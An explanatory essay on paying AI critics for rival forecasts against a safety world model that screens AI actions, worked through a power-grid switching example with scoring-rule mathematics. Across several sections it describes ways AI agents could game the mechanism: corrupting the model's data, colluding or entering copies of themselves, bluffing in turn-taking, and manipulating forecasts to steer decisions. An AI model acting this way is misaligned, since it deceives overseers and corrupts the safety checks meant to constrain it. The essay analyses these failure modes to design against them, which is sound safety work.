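# Paying AI critics for rival probability forecasts against a safety world model

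## What does a safety world model predict, and how can its probabilities be wrong?

A safety world model is a mathematical model that predicts what will happen if people use an AI system's output. Several research programmes aim to use such a model to screen a powerful AI system's actions. The AI system proposes an action, the world model estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and a fixed rule allows or blocks it. The safety of this arrangement depends on how accurate those probabilities are. One way to find inaccurate ones is to reward a critic, an AI system or person who claims that the world model's probabilities are wrong. The critic gives a rival forecast, which is its own probability for the same event, and the reward depends on how much better this forecast scores than the world model's once the outcome is known.

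### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gives the usual description of such systems. It defines an AI system as "guaranteed safe" if the system has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, for instance that the chance of injuring someone stays below a given limit. The verifier uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof that the system complies or, if a proof is not feasible, a bound on the probability that it does not.

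Without a world model, a verifier can only check a computer's inputs and outputs. It might show that a program never prints a certain string, but harm usually happens outside the computer. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on human cells, so it can't be determined by reasoning only about the program that designed the molecule.

The guarantee is that harm has at most a stated probability if the world behaves as the model describes. If the world behaves differently, any amount of harm is possible even when the proof is flawless. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) gives a small example. It describes an AI system that explores puzzle games, writes down the rules it infers, and proves consequences of those rules in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Lean checks that the consequences follow from the rules, but the system can only find out whether the rules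 fit the game by playing more.

Dalrymple and colleagues quantify how much a safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification inside the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an ε of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, this bound is about 90%. No proof inside the model can establish ε, because ε measures the gap between the model and the world.

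One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can account for uncertainty in the world model, and that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate prediction is possible. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit. This last reply seems right, but somebody still has to find the false assumptions, even if writing them down makes them easier to challenge.

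That task grows as AI systems take over the modelling. Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings they know well. For systems that deal with human users or a whole economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning to do much of the modelling, and they warn that many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in situations unlike their training data. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, among them Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to write formal models of nine simple games. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict mechanical audit, which checked that the code ran, the probabilities summed to one, and the states and actions fitted together. Only 28 of those matched the researchers' reference model for the game. Some of the mismatches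 may be harmless, since the comparison also penalises a model for describing the same game in coarser or finer steps. Even so, a model can clearly pass such an audit and still be wrong, and outside a game there is no reference model to compare it with.

### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest effort of this kind is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and aimed to show AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann gives two reasons for changing the plan. AI capabilities had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to general tools for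 modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. ARIA dropped a planned funding call for applications involving physical systems and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects.

This is something of a retreat from probabilistic world models. A proof about software needs only a modest world model, covering the program's permitted inputs and the attacker's powers, whereas models of weather, demand and human behaviour need probabilities. However, energy grids remain on the programme's list of later applications, and Ammann expects the problem of wrong assumptions to become more pressing. As machines produce more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions the proofs start from, which people will have to audit.

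LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio founded, bases its approach on probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given a fixed body of data. A guardrail uses it to estimate how likely an action is to cause a specified harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds the risk of abstaining by more than a threshold. The paper's main theorem says that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in the coordinated way a hidden goal would require. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also does not show that the data are sufficient to recognise the hazards at all, because its standard is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the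 same data, and that reasoner can be wrong too. A predictor could therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem and still give a 2% probability of harm where 5% is correct.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which had more than a hundred contributors, describes quantitative safety verification as neither common nor practical at present for the most capable AI systems. Narrower settings with well-understood equipment and plentiful records look like a more plausible place to begin.

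### An example: switching plans for a power grid

A transmission grid carries electricity between substations over lines, each with a thermal limit on its load. When a line nears that limit, operators can change how the lines connect inside the substations to reroute the power. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) explains that this switching relieves overloads but is difficult to plan because even a small test grid offers a very large number of possible actions. Mistakes can spread because a persistent overload may disconnect a line. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) notes that each disconnection shifts power onto the rest of the network, which can then overload too.

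Researchers have therefore trained AI systems to choose the switching actions. The survey *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) lists a range of these systems and a series of open competitions that the French grid operator RTE helped launch.

Imagine, then, an AI system that drafts switching plans for a grid operator. Before anyone carries out a plan, a world model takes in the plan, the state of the grid and the forecasts of weather and demand, and returns the probability p that the plan causes an overload within a day. For each of the plans in question it gives p = 2%. The operator's safety specification permits anything up to 3%, so the plans go ahead. A critic looks at the same plans and states q = 5%. (All the figures are invented.)

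To score these numbers, the operator needs an event that people can check. Let y = 1 if any line exceeds its thermal limit in the 24 hours after the switching, and y = 0 if none does. The event resolves, meaning that it is settled whether it happened, when the day is over. This reading also counts an overload that would have occurred without the plan, which is a cost of using something observable, and both forecasts refer to the event so defined. The disagreement matters in practice. Over a thousand such plans the world model's figure implies about 20 overloads and the critic's about 50, and if the critic is right the specification should have blocked every plan. (World models can also give a range, or an upper limit such as "at most 2%", and those need separate treatment.)

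### Why the critic has no counterexample

A critic can show most flaws in a world model directly. If the model omits a line, the critic can point to that line. A proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. A single overload of the northern line refutes the rule "this plan never overloads the northern line". In the puzzle games above, one unexpected move was likewise enough to expose an error, because the rules were fixed and feedback was immediate.

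A forecast of 2% is different because it allows for overloads. If the figure is right for each of a hundred plans, and the plans do not affect one another, the chance of at least one overload is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A critic who reports a single overload therefore hasn't shown that the forecast is wrong. A day without an overload doesn't show that it is right either, since 95% of days should have none even if the critic's forecast of 5% is correct.

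Computer scientists who verify random systems have long faced a version of this problem. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) points out that a single run of the system is enough to refute an ordinary property. Refuting a requirement such as "every message arrives with probability at least 0.99", the kind of property that *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) considers, takes a set of failing runs whose combined probability exceeds the limit. For example, if a message can be lost in three ways, each with probability 0.4%, each is within the permitted 1% but together they exceed it.

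That technique does not help the critic, though, because it takes probabilities such as the 0.4% from the model and adds them up. It can show that a system violates its specification according to the model, but not that the 0.4% should have been 1%. The grid critic disputes the model's own numbers, so it needs evidence from outside the model.

The critic might be able to explain what is wrong with the world model. Perhaps the model treats failures on two neighbouring lines as independent when the same storm can hit both. Engineers can examine a flaw this specific and repair the model without waiting for a single outcome. Rival forecasts are for the remaining cases, where the critic's 5% comes from a pattern across thousands of past plans that neither the critic nor anyone else can turn into a checkable objection. The two sets of forecasts can then be compared only by how well they match what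 happens.

### Calibration, sharpness and scores

Forecasters call a set of forecasts well calibrated if events given probability r happen about a fraction r of the time. For example, about one in fifty plans given a 2% chance of an overload should lead to one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, stress that calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, so nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone.

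Sharpness, by contrast, is a property of the forecasts alone. It is how far they are from the average rate, towards 0 or 1. A world model that rates every plan at 2% has no sharpness if 2% is the average rate. One that rates most plans at 0.1% and a few at 20% is sharper, whether or not those probabilities are accurate. According to the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* page, forecasts with little sharpness give planners little information beyond the historical average.

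Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example of how a calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Suppose it rains every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another announces 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a world model of the grid could pass a calibration test and still fail to distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones.

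A scoring rule accounts for both properties by assigning a number S(r, y) to each forecast r once the outcome y is known. Some plausible rules reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster earns r points if the overload happens and 1 − r if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is 5% expects 0.05r + 0.95(1 − r) points, which is largest at r = 0, so they maximize their expected score by declaring an overload impossible. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's real belief gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower one.

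*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) lists the Brier score and the log score, both strictly proper, among the most widely used scoring rules for yes-or-no events. The Brier score is −(r − y)², and the log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For both, higher is better and the maximum is zero. The world model's 2% forecast scores as follows.

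| Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| No overload (y = 0) | −(0.02 − 0)² = −0.0004 | ln 0.98 ≈ −0.020 |
| Overload (y = 1) | −(0.02 − 1)² = −0.9604 | ln 0.02 ≈ −3.912 |

Conventions for the Brier score vary. Many publications drop the minus sign, so that lower is better; Foster and Hart's two rain forecasters score 0 and 1/4 on that scale. Gneiting and Raftery keep the minus sign but add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. The Brier score used here never falls below −1, but the log score has no lower limit and gives minus infinity to a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens.

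A little algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes the probability is b and states r, the expected score is

−b(1 − r)² − (1 − b)r² = −(r − b)² − b(1 − b).

The last term does not depend on r. The first is zero when r = b and negative otherwise, so a critic gets its highest expected score only by stating the probability it believes. A critic who believes 5% expects a score of −0.0475 from stating 5% and −0.0484 from stating 2%. The expected log score, b ln r + (1 − b) ln(1 − r), also peaks only at r = b, where its slope, b/r − (1 − b)/(1 − r), is zero.

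These statements are about expected scores, and on a single day a worse forecaster can score better. If no overload occurs, a reckless forecast of 0% gets a perfect score of zero under both rules and beats forecasts of 2% and 5%, whatever the true risk was.

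## How is the critic paid once the outcomes are known?

The grid operator pays the critic the score difference, S(q, y) − S(p, y), which is the critic's score minus the world model's score on the same event. A critic that copies the world model's forecast, p, therefore always receives zero. The operator subtracts the world model's score because the critic's score alone is little evidence of whether it knows more than the world model. If the operator instead paid the critic its Brier score plus one point, so that the payment was never negative, copying would be well rewarded. With a true risk of 5%, a critic that states 5% would expect 0.9525 points per plan and one that copies the world model's 2% would expect 0.9516, so nearly all the money would buy a forecast the operator already has.

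### The procedure

For a single switching plan, the payment works as follows.

1. The operator fixes the event, the deadline and the measurements that will settle it.
2. The world model gives its probability p, and the operator locks it.
3. The critic commits to its own probability q and deposits the most it could lose.
4. The deadline passes and the event resolves.
5. The operator pays the critic S(q, y) − S(p, y) times an agreed sum of money. If the result is negative, the operator takes it out of the deposit.

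If the world model could revise its forecast p after seeing the critic's forecast q, it could copy q and the critic would earn nothing. The critic should commit soon after the model does and without newer data. If it could wait until noon, when the morning's real demand is known, it could outscore even the best forecast possible the night before, and the score difference would then measure its extra information.

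*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a platform that uses such a commitment. AI agents on the platform forecast questions taken from the prediction market Polymarket. Before the deadline, each agent publishes a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, of its forecasts combined with a secret number. After the deadline, it publishes the forecasts and the number, and a program checks that they match the hash. This prevents rivals from reading the forecasts early and the agent from changing them after it has committed.

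### Why honesty remains the best policy

Suppose the critic believes that the probability of an overload is b. If it states q, its expected payment is

E[S(q, y) − S(p, y)] = E[S(q, y)] − E[S(p, y)],

where E averages over the two outcomes using the critic's belief b. The last term does not contain q. The critic's choice therefore affects only E[S(q, y)], and under a strictly proper scoring rule that term is largest at q = b and nowhere else. Subtracting the model's score changes how much the critic earns but not which statement earns it the most.

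This proof assumes that the critic cannot change p, the world model's forecast. If a critic believes the probability is 5% and lowers the world model's forecast from 2% to 1%, perhaps by corrupting the model's data, it raises its own expected Brier payment from 0.0009 to 0.0016.

The proof also assumes that the critic has no other stake in what it reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers AI agents whose reports earn a score and also trigger an approval that the agents care about. These agents report honestly only if the approval rule is affine, meaning that approval changes in a straight line with the reported probability. A cut-off such as the grid's 3% limit is not affine. The simplest remedy is to base the decision on whether the plan goes ahead on p alone and to use q only for scoring.

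When forecasts influence the choice of action, *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a way to adjust the payment, taken from earlier work. The decision maker chooses at random, giving every action some chance, and divides the payment by the probability of the action it took. If a plan had a 10% chance of going ahead and did, the critic receives ten times the usual amount. Its expected payment is then the same as if it had forecast every action in a separate market.

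How much can an honest critic expect? By the formula for expected Brier scores given earlier, the critic's expected score minus the model's is

(p − b)² − (q − b)²,

which equals (q − p)² when q = b. An honest critic expects to earn the square of its disagreement with the model.

Under the log score the same subtraction, at q = b, gives

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, since moving from 2% to 5% gives 0.0163 and moving from 5% to 2% gives 0.0121. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) explains that every proper scoring rule has a divergence of this general kind, which can be read as the value of the information that moved a forecaster from the old belief to the new one, measured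 in expected score. On that reading, the critic earns the value of the information it has that the world model lacks.

These expectations rest on the critic's own belief, which may be wrong. If the true probability is t, the average Brier payment is (p − t)² − (q − t)², so the critic profits on average whenever q is closer to the truth than p is. With p = 2% and q = 5%, it profits on average if t is above 3.5% (about 3.3% under the log score). A critic that says 5% when the truth is 4% therefore profits on average, so an average profit does not show that its forecast is right. If p is right, every other forecast loses on average. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* uses this property as an alternative definition of a proper rule.

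### The payment in the grid example

The world model says 2% and the critic says 5%. The score differences are as follows.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment if there is an overload | +0.0579 | +0.916 |
| Payment if there is none | −0.0021 | −0.031 |
| Expected payment if 5% is true | +0.0009 | +0.0163 |
| Expected payment if 2% is true | −0.0009 | −0.0121 |

The first Brier figure is −(0.05 − 1)² + (0.02 − 1)² = −0.9025 + 0.9604 = 0.0579. The first log figure is ln(0.05/0.02). At a true risk of 5%, the expected Brier payment is the average of the two outcomes' payments, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.05 × 0.0579 − 0.95 × 0.0021 = 0.0009, which matches the formula's value of (0.05 − 0.02)².

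Suppose the operator pays £10,000 per Brier point. The critic receives £579 for a plan that leads to an overload and loses £21 on one that does not. If the critic is right, about 50 of every thousand plans lead to an overload. The critic receives £28,950 for those and loses £19,950 on the other 950, a profit of £9,000. If the world model is right, only about 20 plans lead to an overload, so the critic receives £11,580 and loses £20,580, a net loss of £9,000. In both cases the critic loses a small amount on most plans and can recover it only from the rare overloads.

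The operator can multiply either score by any positive sum of money and honest reporting will still be the critic's best strategy, so the larger log figures don't mean that the log rule has to pay more. The choice between the two rules depends on other differences.

### Hanson's market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson developed this payment for a different purpose, combining many people's knowledge into one forecast. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) starts from the weaknesses of two older methods. A scoring rule works well for one forecaster, but several forecasters will give several answers. A betting market produces a single price, but only if people are willing to trade. If one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they lack that information, nobody will take the other side of the bet, and the price won't reflect what that person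 knows. A lone critic with an unexplained hunch about overloads would have much the same trouble finding someone to bet against.

Hanson's solution, the market scoring rule, keeps one current probability that anyone may replace. Anyone who replaces it receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one. Nobody can alter the previous report, so the proof above applies at each step. If the operator starts the process at the world model's p, the first critic's payment equals the score difference.

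Because that payment can be negative, Hanson requires each reporter to show that it can cover a loss, for example with a deposit. Under the Brier score, the grid critic needs to deposit only £21 to state 5%. A critic that states 0% would have to deposit £396, because it would lose 0.0396 points if an overload occurred. Under the log score, that critic's possible loss is infinite, so no deposit would be enough.

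Payments to successive critics have a convenient property, which Hanson (2007) sets out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. If the reports are r₁, r₂, …, r_T and the starting point is r₀ = p, the total payment is

[S(r₁, y) − S(p, y)] + [S(r₂, y) − S(r₁, y)] + … + [S(r_T, y) − S(r_{T−1}, y)] = S(r_T, y) − S(p, y).

Every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last report and the model's remain. Suppose three critics in turn move the grid forecast to 5%, 8% and 4%. Their Brier payments are:

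| Report | If overload | If none |
|---|---|---|
| First critic: 2% to 5% | +0.0579 | −0.0021 |
| Second critic: 5% to 8% | +0.0561 | −0.0039 |
| Third critic: 8% to 4% | −0.0752 | +0.0048 |
| Total | +0.0388 | −0.0012 |

The totals are what a single critic would have received for moving the forecast straight from 2% to 4%.

This limits what the operator can lose. The operator loses most when the last report gives probability 1 to the outcome that occurs, as Chen and Pennock (2012) explain in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*. The maximum loss is therefore a perfect score minus the initial report's score, however many critics take part. In the grid example, this is 0.9604 Brier points, or £9,604, if an overload occurs, and £4 if none occurs.

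Under the log score, the limit on the critic's payment when the event happens is −ln p, which is 3.9 points for p = 2% and 9.2 points for p = 0.01%. There is no limit for p = 0. This matters in practice because a safety world model will often give very small probabilities. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) lists a bounded loss among the basic requirements for such a market, and the log score fails this requirement if the model ever gives an event zero probability. Under the Brier score, the limit never exceeds one point.

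The likely cost is much lower than the maximum. Suppose the model's forecast of p = 2% is accurate and the last critic always knows the outcome. Under the log score, the operator then expects to pay −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which Hanson identifies as the entropy of the initial forecast and which is about 0.098 points per plan. Under the Brier score, the expected payment is p(1 − p), or 0.0196 points, about £196. All these limits depend on collecting the critics' losses, because the intermediate scores no longer cancel if the operator waives those losses.

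### Paying critics in sequence or in parallel

The operator could instead compare each critic with the world model separately. If ten critics all correctly state 5%, each then expects to earn £9 per plan, for a total of £90. Under the sequential rule, the first critic earns the £9 and the other nine earn nothing, because they add nothing to the first forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer list avoiding double payment for the same information as one of the rule's advantages. The saving matters more with AI critics than with people, because a program can enter many copies of itself. These copies would multiply its income if each were paid separately, but not under the sequential rule, where ten small revisions earn exactly as much in total as one large one.

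Parallel payment also gives critics a reason to collude. In Neyman's example, three experts put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%. If all three agree to say 60%, their combined Brier score rises by 0.14 whether or not it rains (0.28 on Neyman's scale, which doubles every figure). They can share the gain, and the person paying them never learns that they disagreed. Subtracting the same model score from each expert's score does not remove this incentive, because it lowers the honest and collusive totals equally.

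Neyman's mechanism prevents any group of experts from misreporting in a way that leaves the group better off under one outcome and no worse off under any other. It pays each expert its own Brier score minus a multiple of the score of the other experts' average forecast, plus a correction term. A group can still find misreports that every member expects to be profitable, and whether any mechanism that rewards honest reporting can prevent those too is an open question in Neyman's thesis.

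When critics are paid in sequence, a critic with several turns may gain by misleading the others. It can state a probability it does not believe, wait for another critic to build on it, and then be paid for correcting the result. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) analyse this problem for Hanson's rule with the log score in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. They confirm that honesty is optimal on a critic's last turn, but whether it is optimal earlier depends on how the critics' pieces of information are related.

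Two grid critics may each have a noisy reading of the same hidden fault, with errors that are unrelated once the fault's presence or absence is given. Chen and colleagues prove that immediate honesty is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no critic gains by departing alone. The critic who goes first also earns more, because the second reading adds less. In a different case, one critic knows how high tomorrow's demand will be and the other knows which line will be out for repairs. These two facts are unrelated, but together they determine whether a line overloads. Going second is then more profitable, and immediate honesty is no longer an equilibrium when critics can return for another turn. Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payments for later reports, which makes waiting and bluffing less attractive.

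Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, generalise the result. Signals are substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, as with a barometer reading and a cloudy sky for someone predicting rain. They are complements if each is worth more once the other is known, as with temperature and dew point, which reveal the humidity only together. In their model, traders report as early as possible when their signals are strong substitutes and as late as possible when they are strong complements. A designer can't always prevent the delay by changing the scoring rule, because some sets of signals are not substitutes under any scoring rule.

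The most practical arrangement for a grid operator is probably to let each critic report once, in an order the operator sets. Each critic's turn is then its last, so the argument for honesty holds. However, the operator has to be able to tell whether two critics are the same program under two names, since otherwise one critic can take several turns.

### Has anyone built this?

No published system appears to pay AI critics for rival forecasts against a safety world model. The mechanism combines proper scoring rules, score differences between competing forecasts, Hanson's sequential payments, and sealed commitments. Each has its own theory or record of use, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

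*Foresight Arena* is the most similar deployed system. Its "Alpha Score" is the score difference with a market price in place of the world model's p. If the market price implies 60%, an agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. However, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov built the platform to benchmark forecasting ability, and the results they present come from a simulation.

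*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) is the closest work in AI safety research. It gives each AI predictor its own score minus the average score of the others, which for two predictors is the difference between their scores. The aim is to stop predictors from steering decisions. Suppose one action leads to a good outcome with probability 50% and another with probability 25%. A lone predictor's expected log score is −0.69 if it is honest and the decision maker takes the better action. If it understates that action's chances so that the decision maker takes the worse but more predictable one, its expected score rises to −0.56. With two competing predictors, switching to the more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither gains an advantage. In a toy environment, training on this difference improved the predictors' accuracy and could remove manipulation they had already learned.

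Hudson's main proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and respond to one another, but a locked world model does neither. If the model is badly wrong about some plans, a critic earns most from those plans and has an incentive to get them chosen. The cancellation therefore does not protect an operator who lets the critic influence which plans go ahead.

*AI safety via market making* proposes a similar-sounding scheme that bases the reward on a change of opinion. One model predicts what a person will conclude about a question, and a second model tries to produce an argument that moves the person as far as possible from that prediction. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) implements the idea with language models. The scheme can cover questions that no measurement will ever settle, but it can also reward a persuasive falsehood. Measurements on the lines determine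 the grid critic's payment, so that critic has nobody to persuade.

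## Which scoring rule should set the payment, and what does it teach an AI critic?

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives the critic its highest expected payment for an honest forecast, so the operator needs some other reason to choose one. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong forecast. Under the Brier score, the average penalty depends only on the distance between the forecast and the true risk. A critic that says 1% when the true risk is 2% loses as much, on average, as one that says 41% when it is 40%. The log score penalizes the first error about 19 times as much as the second, because the ratio between the forecast and the true risk matters more than the distance.

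### How each rule weighs errors

Any proper scoring rule can be broken down into scores for simple decisions. Someone who blocks a plan whenever the stated risk exceeds a cutoff c needs to know only whether the forecast is above c. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a score based on this decision measures the loss of a person for whom a false alarm is c/(1 − c) times as bad as a missed event. The grid operator's 3% limit therefore makes sense if an overload is about 32 times as bad as blocking a harmless plan. A payment based on that cutoff alone would be proper but not strictly proper, because a critic would earn the same by stating 5% or 50%.

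Strictly proper rules add up such scores over all cutoffs and give each cutoff a weight w(c). If the critic's q is higher than the world model's p, its expected payment is, up to a constant factor,

∫ (t − c) w(c) dc, with c running from p to q.

Only cutoffs between the two forecasts affect the payment, because anyone with a cutoff outside that range would make the same decision with either forecast. The critic gains from cutoffs below the true risk t and loses from those above it.

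The Brier score gives every cutoff the same weight. The log score gives a cutoff c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(r² + (1 − r)²), where r is the reported probability, and its weight is highest at 50%. In the beta family, the operator sets the weight, c^(α−1)(1 − c)^(β−1), by choosing α and β. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use this family to score AI agents' estimates of their own chances of success. They note that it is strictly proper for all positive α and β, includes the Brier score (α = β = 1), and has the log score as a limiting case.

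The table shows the average penalty for each of two equally large errors when the true risk is 2%. The operator can rescale any rule, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful.

| Rule | Cost of stating 1% | Cost of stating 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000100 | 0.000100 |
| Log | 0.00391 | 0.00194 |
| Spherical | 0.0000520 | 0.0000542 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.0000436 | 0.0000793 |
| Beta(¼, 1) | 0.000325 | 0.000190 |

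The first three rows illustrate a general result proved in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012). When two forecasts miss the truth by the same amount in opposite directions, the log score ranks the more uncertain one higher, the spherical score ranks the more confident one higher, and the Brier score ranks them equally. For a rare harm, the more confident forecast understates the danger, so the spherical score is a slightly odd choice for a safety payment, although the difference here is only about 4%.

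Beta(2, 8) is more misleading. It gives very small risks little weight, although its peak at a cutoff of 12.5% makes it look like a rule for low probabilities. The weight falls to zero as the cutoff approaches zero, and below about 1.5% it is smaller than that of a Brier score with the same total weight. At a true risk of 2%, overstating the danger reduces the critic's expected payment nearly twice as much as understating it. To emphasise very small risks, the operator needs an α below 1, as in the last row.

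### A risk of one in a thousand

These differences can decide who gets paid. Suppose the true risk of an overload is 0.1%, the world model's forecast is 0% and the critic's is 0.3%. The critic overestimates the risk by a factor of three, while the world model's forecast rules out an overload that could happen.

| Rule | Payment if overload | Payment if none | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | +0.00599 | −0.000009 | −0.000003 |
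| Log | unlimited | −0.0030 | unlimited |
| Log, forecasts below 0.1% raised to 0.1% | +1.10 | −0.0020 | −0.0009 |
| Log, forecasts below 0.01% raised to 0.01% | +3.40 | −0.0029 | +0.0005 |
| Beta(¼, 1) | +0.234 | −0.00014 | +0.00009 |

Under the Brier score, the critic loses on average because its forecast is 0.2 percentage points from the truth and the model's is 0.1 points away. At £10,000 per point of Brier score, the average loss is 3p per plan. Under the log score, the critic loses a little on each day without an overload, but the first overload earns it an infinite payment.

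An operator with a risk limit of 3% would approve the plan on either forecast, so the model's error would do no harm. With a limit of 0.05%, the model's forecast of zero would let through a plan that the operator should have blocked. With a limit of 0.2%, the critic's forecast would block a plan that was within the limit. The Brier score favors the model because it weights all possible limits equally, and more of them lie between 0.1% and 0.3% than below 0.1%. That is defensible for someone with no particular reason to care about the smallest limits, but an operator guarding against a catastrophe has such a reason.

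### Jewson's objection to the Brier score

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks results like this one disqualify the rule. In his main example, an event has a true probability of 1/10, and one forecaster says 0 while another says 1/4. On the usual scale, where lower is better, the first forecaster's average Brier score is better by 1/80. Jewson finds this plainly wrong, because the event that the first forecaster ruled out happens about one time in ten, while the second forecaster's low probability is only somewhat off. He gets the same ranking with a true probability of 1/1000 and forecasts of 0 and 1/400. He proposes using the likelihood instead, which is the product of the probabilities a forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred. Its logarithm is the total log score, and a single forecast of zero for something that then happens makes the likelihood zero.

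Jewson admits that he cannot prove the Brier score wrong and is appealing to intuition. He also limits the argument to users who do not know in advance what decisions they will make. Users who do know can compare forecasts by the quality of those decisions. A grid operator with a fixed 3% limit is closer to this second group, so the argument is weaker for that operator.

He goes too far in warning that the Brier score will over-encourage forecasts of zero, because a critic that believes the risk is 0.1% still does best by saying so. But its incentive to do so is tiny. Stating 0 instead lowers its average score by 0.000001 points, or one penny at £10,000 per point, which is too little to motivate much research. Neyman recommends the log score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it gives the forecaster a reason to think hard before stating a tiny number.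 *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* suggests the Brier score for cases where overconfidence is less dangerous, which is compatible with Neyman's advice.

The log score can require an unlimited payment, even to a critic that chose its forecast of 0.3% arbitrarily, and nobody can pay that. People who use the log score therefore set a minimum for the probabilities, and the details of that minimum matter a good deal.

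Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, point out that a log score with such a floor is no longer exactly proper. Suppose the operator never lets the probability inside the logarithm fall below 0.1%. A critic that states 0 then loses 6.9 points if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Any critic that believes the risk is below about 0.27% therefore does best by stating 0, the forecast the log score was meant to discourage. The operator can avoid this by clipping the forecast itself, so that anything below 0.1% counts as 0.1% whether or not the event happens. Critics then gain nothing by misstating their beliefs, though they also have no reason to distinguish between risks below 0.1%.

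Clipping can also reverse the result, as the table shows. With a floor of 0.1%, the operator raises the model's forecast of 0 to 0.1%, which happens to be exactly right, so the critic loses. With a floor of 0.01%, the critic profits again. The floor should therefore be well below the smallest risk that could change a decision. The operator should also use the raised figure when it decides whether a plan goes ahead, because otherwise it scores the model on a forecast it did not use.

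A beta rule with a small α is a tidier compromise. Its weight rises as the forecast approaches zero, like the log score's, but the payment stays finite even when the model's forecast is 0. With β = 1, a critic facing a forecast of 0 profits on average as long as its own forecast is less than (1 + 1/α) times the true risk. That multiple is two for the Brier score (α = 1), three for α = ½ and five for α = ¼. The log score, as the limiting case, has no such ceiling. Under Beta(¼, 1), scaled so that the weights sum to one, a critic can earn at most 0.8 points on an event.

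When the dispute over a plan is between 2% and 5%, the Brier score seems good enough, and its deposits and losses are easy to work out. For risks around one in a thousand or below, a beta rule with α well under 1 or a log score with a very low floor looks better. Nobody seems to have tried paying critics by either rule.

### What the rules teach in training

Developers can use the payment as a reward and adjust an AI critic's parameters until it earns more, rather than relying on it to reason about its incentives as a human expert might. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has a language model answer the same question several times, then reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average. All the answers are compared with the same world-model forecast, so the world model's score cancels when GRPO subtracts the average. Training on the difference between the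 critic's score and the world model's is therefore the same as training on the critic's score alone, and experiments with ordinary AI forecasters apply to critics as well.

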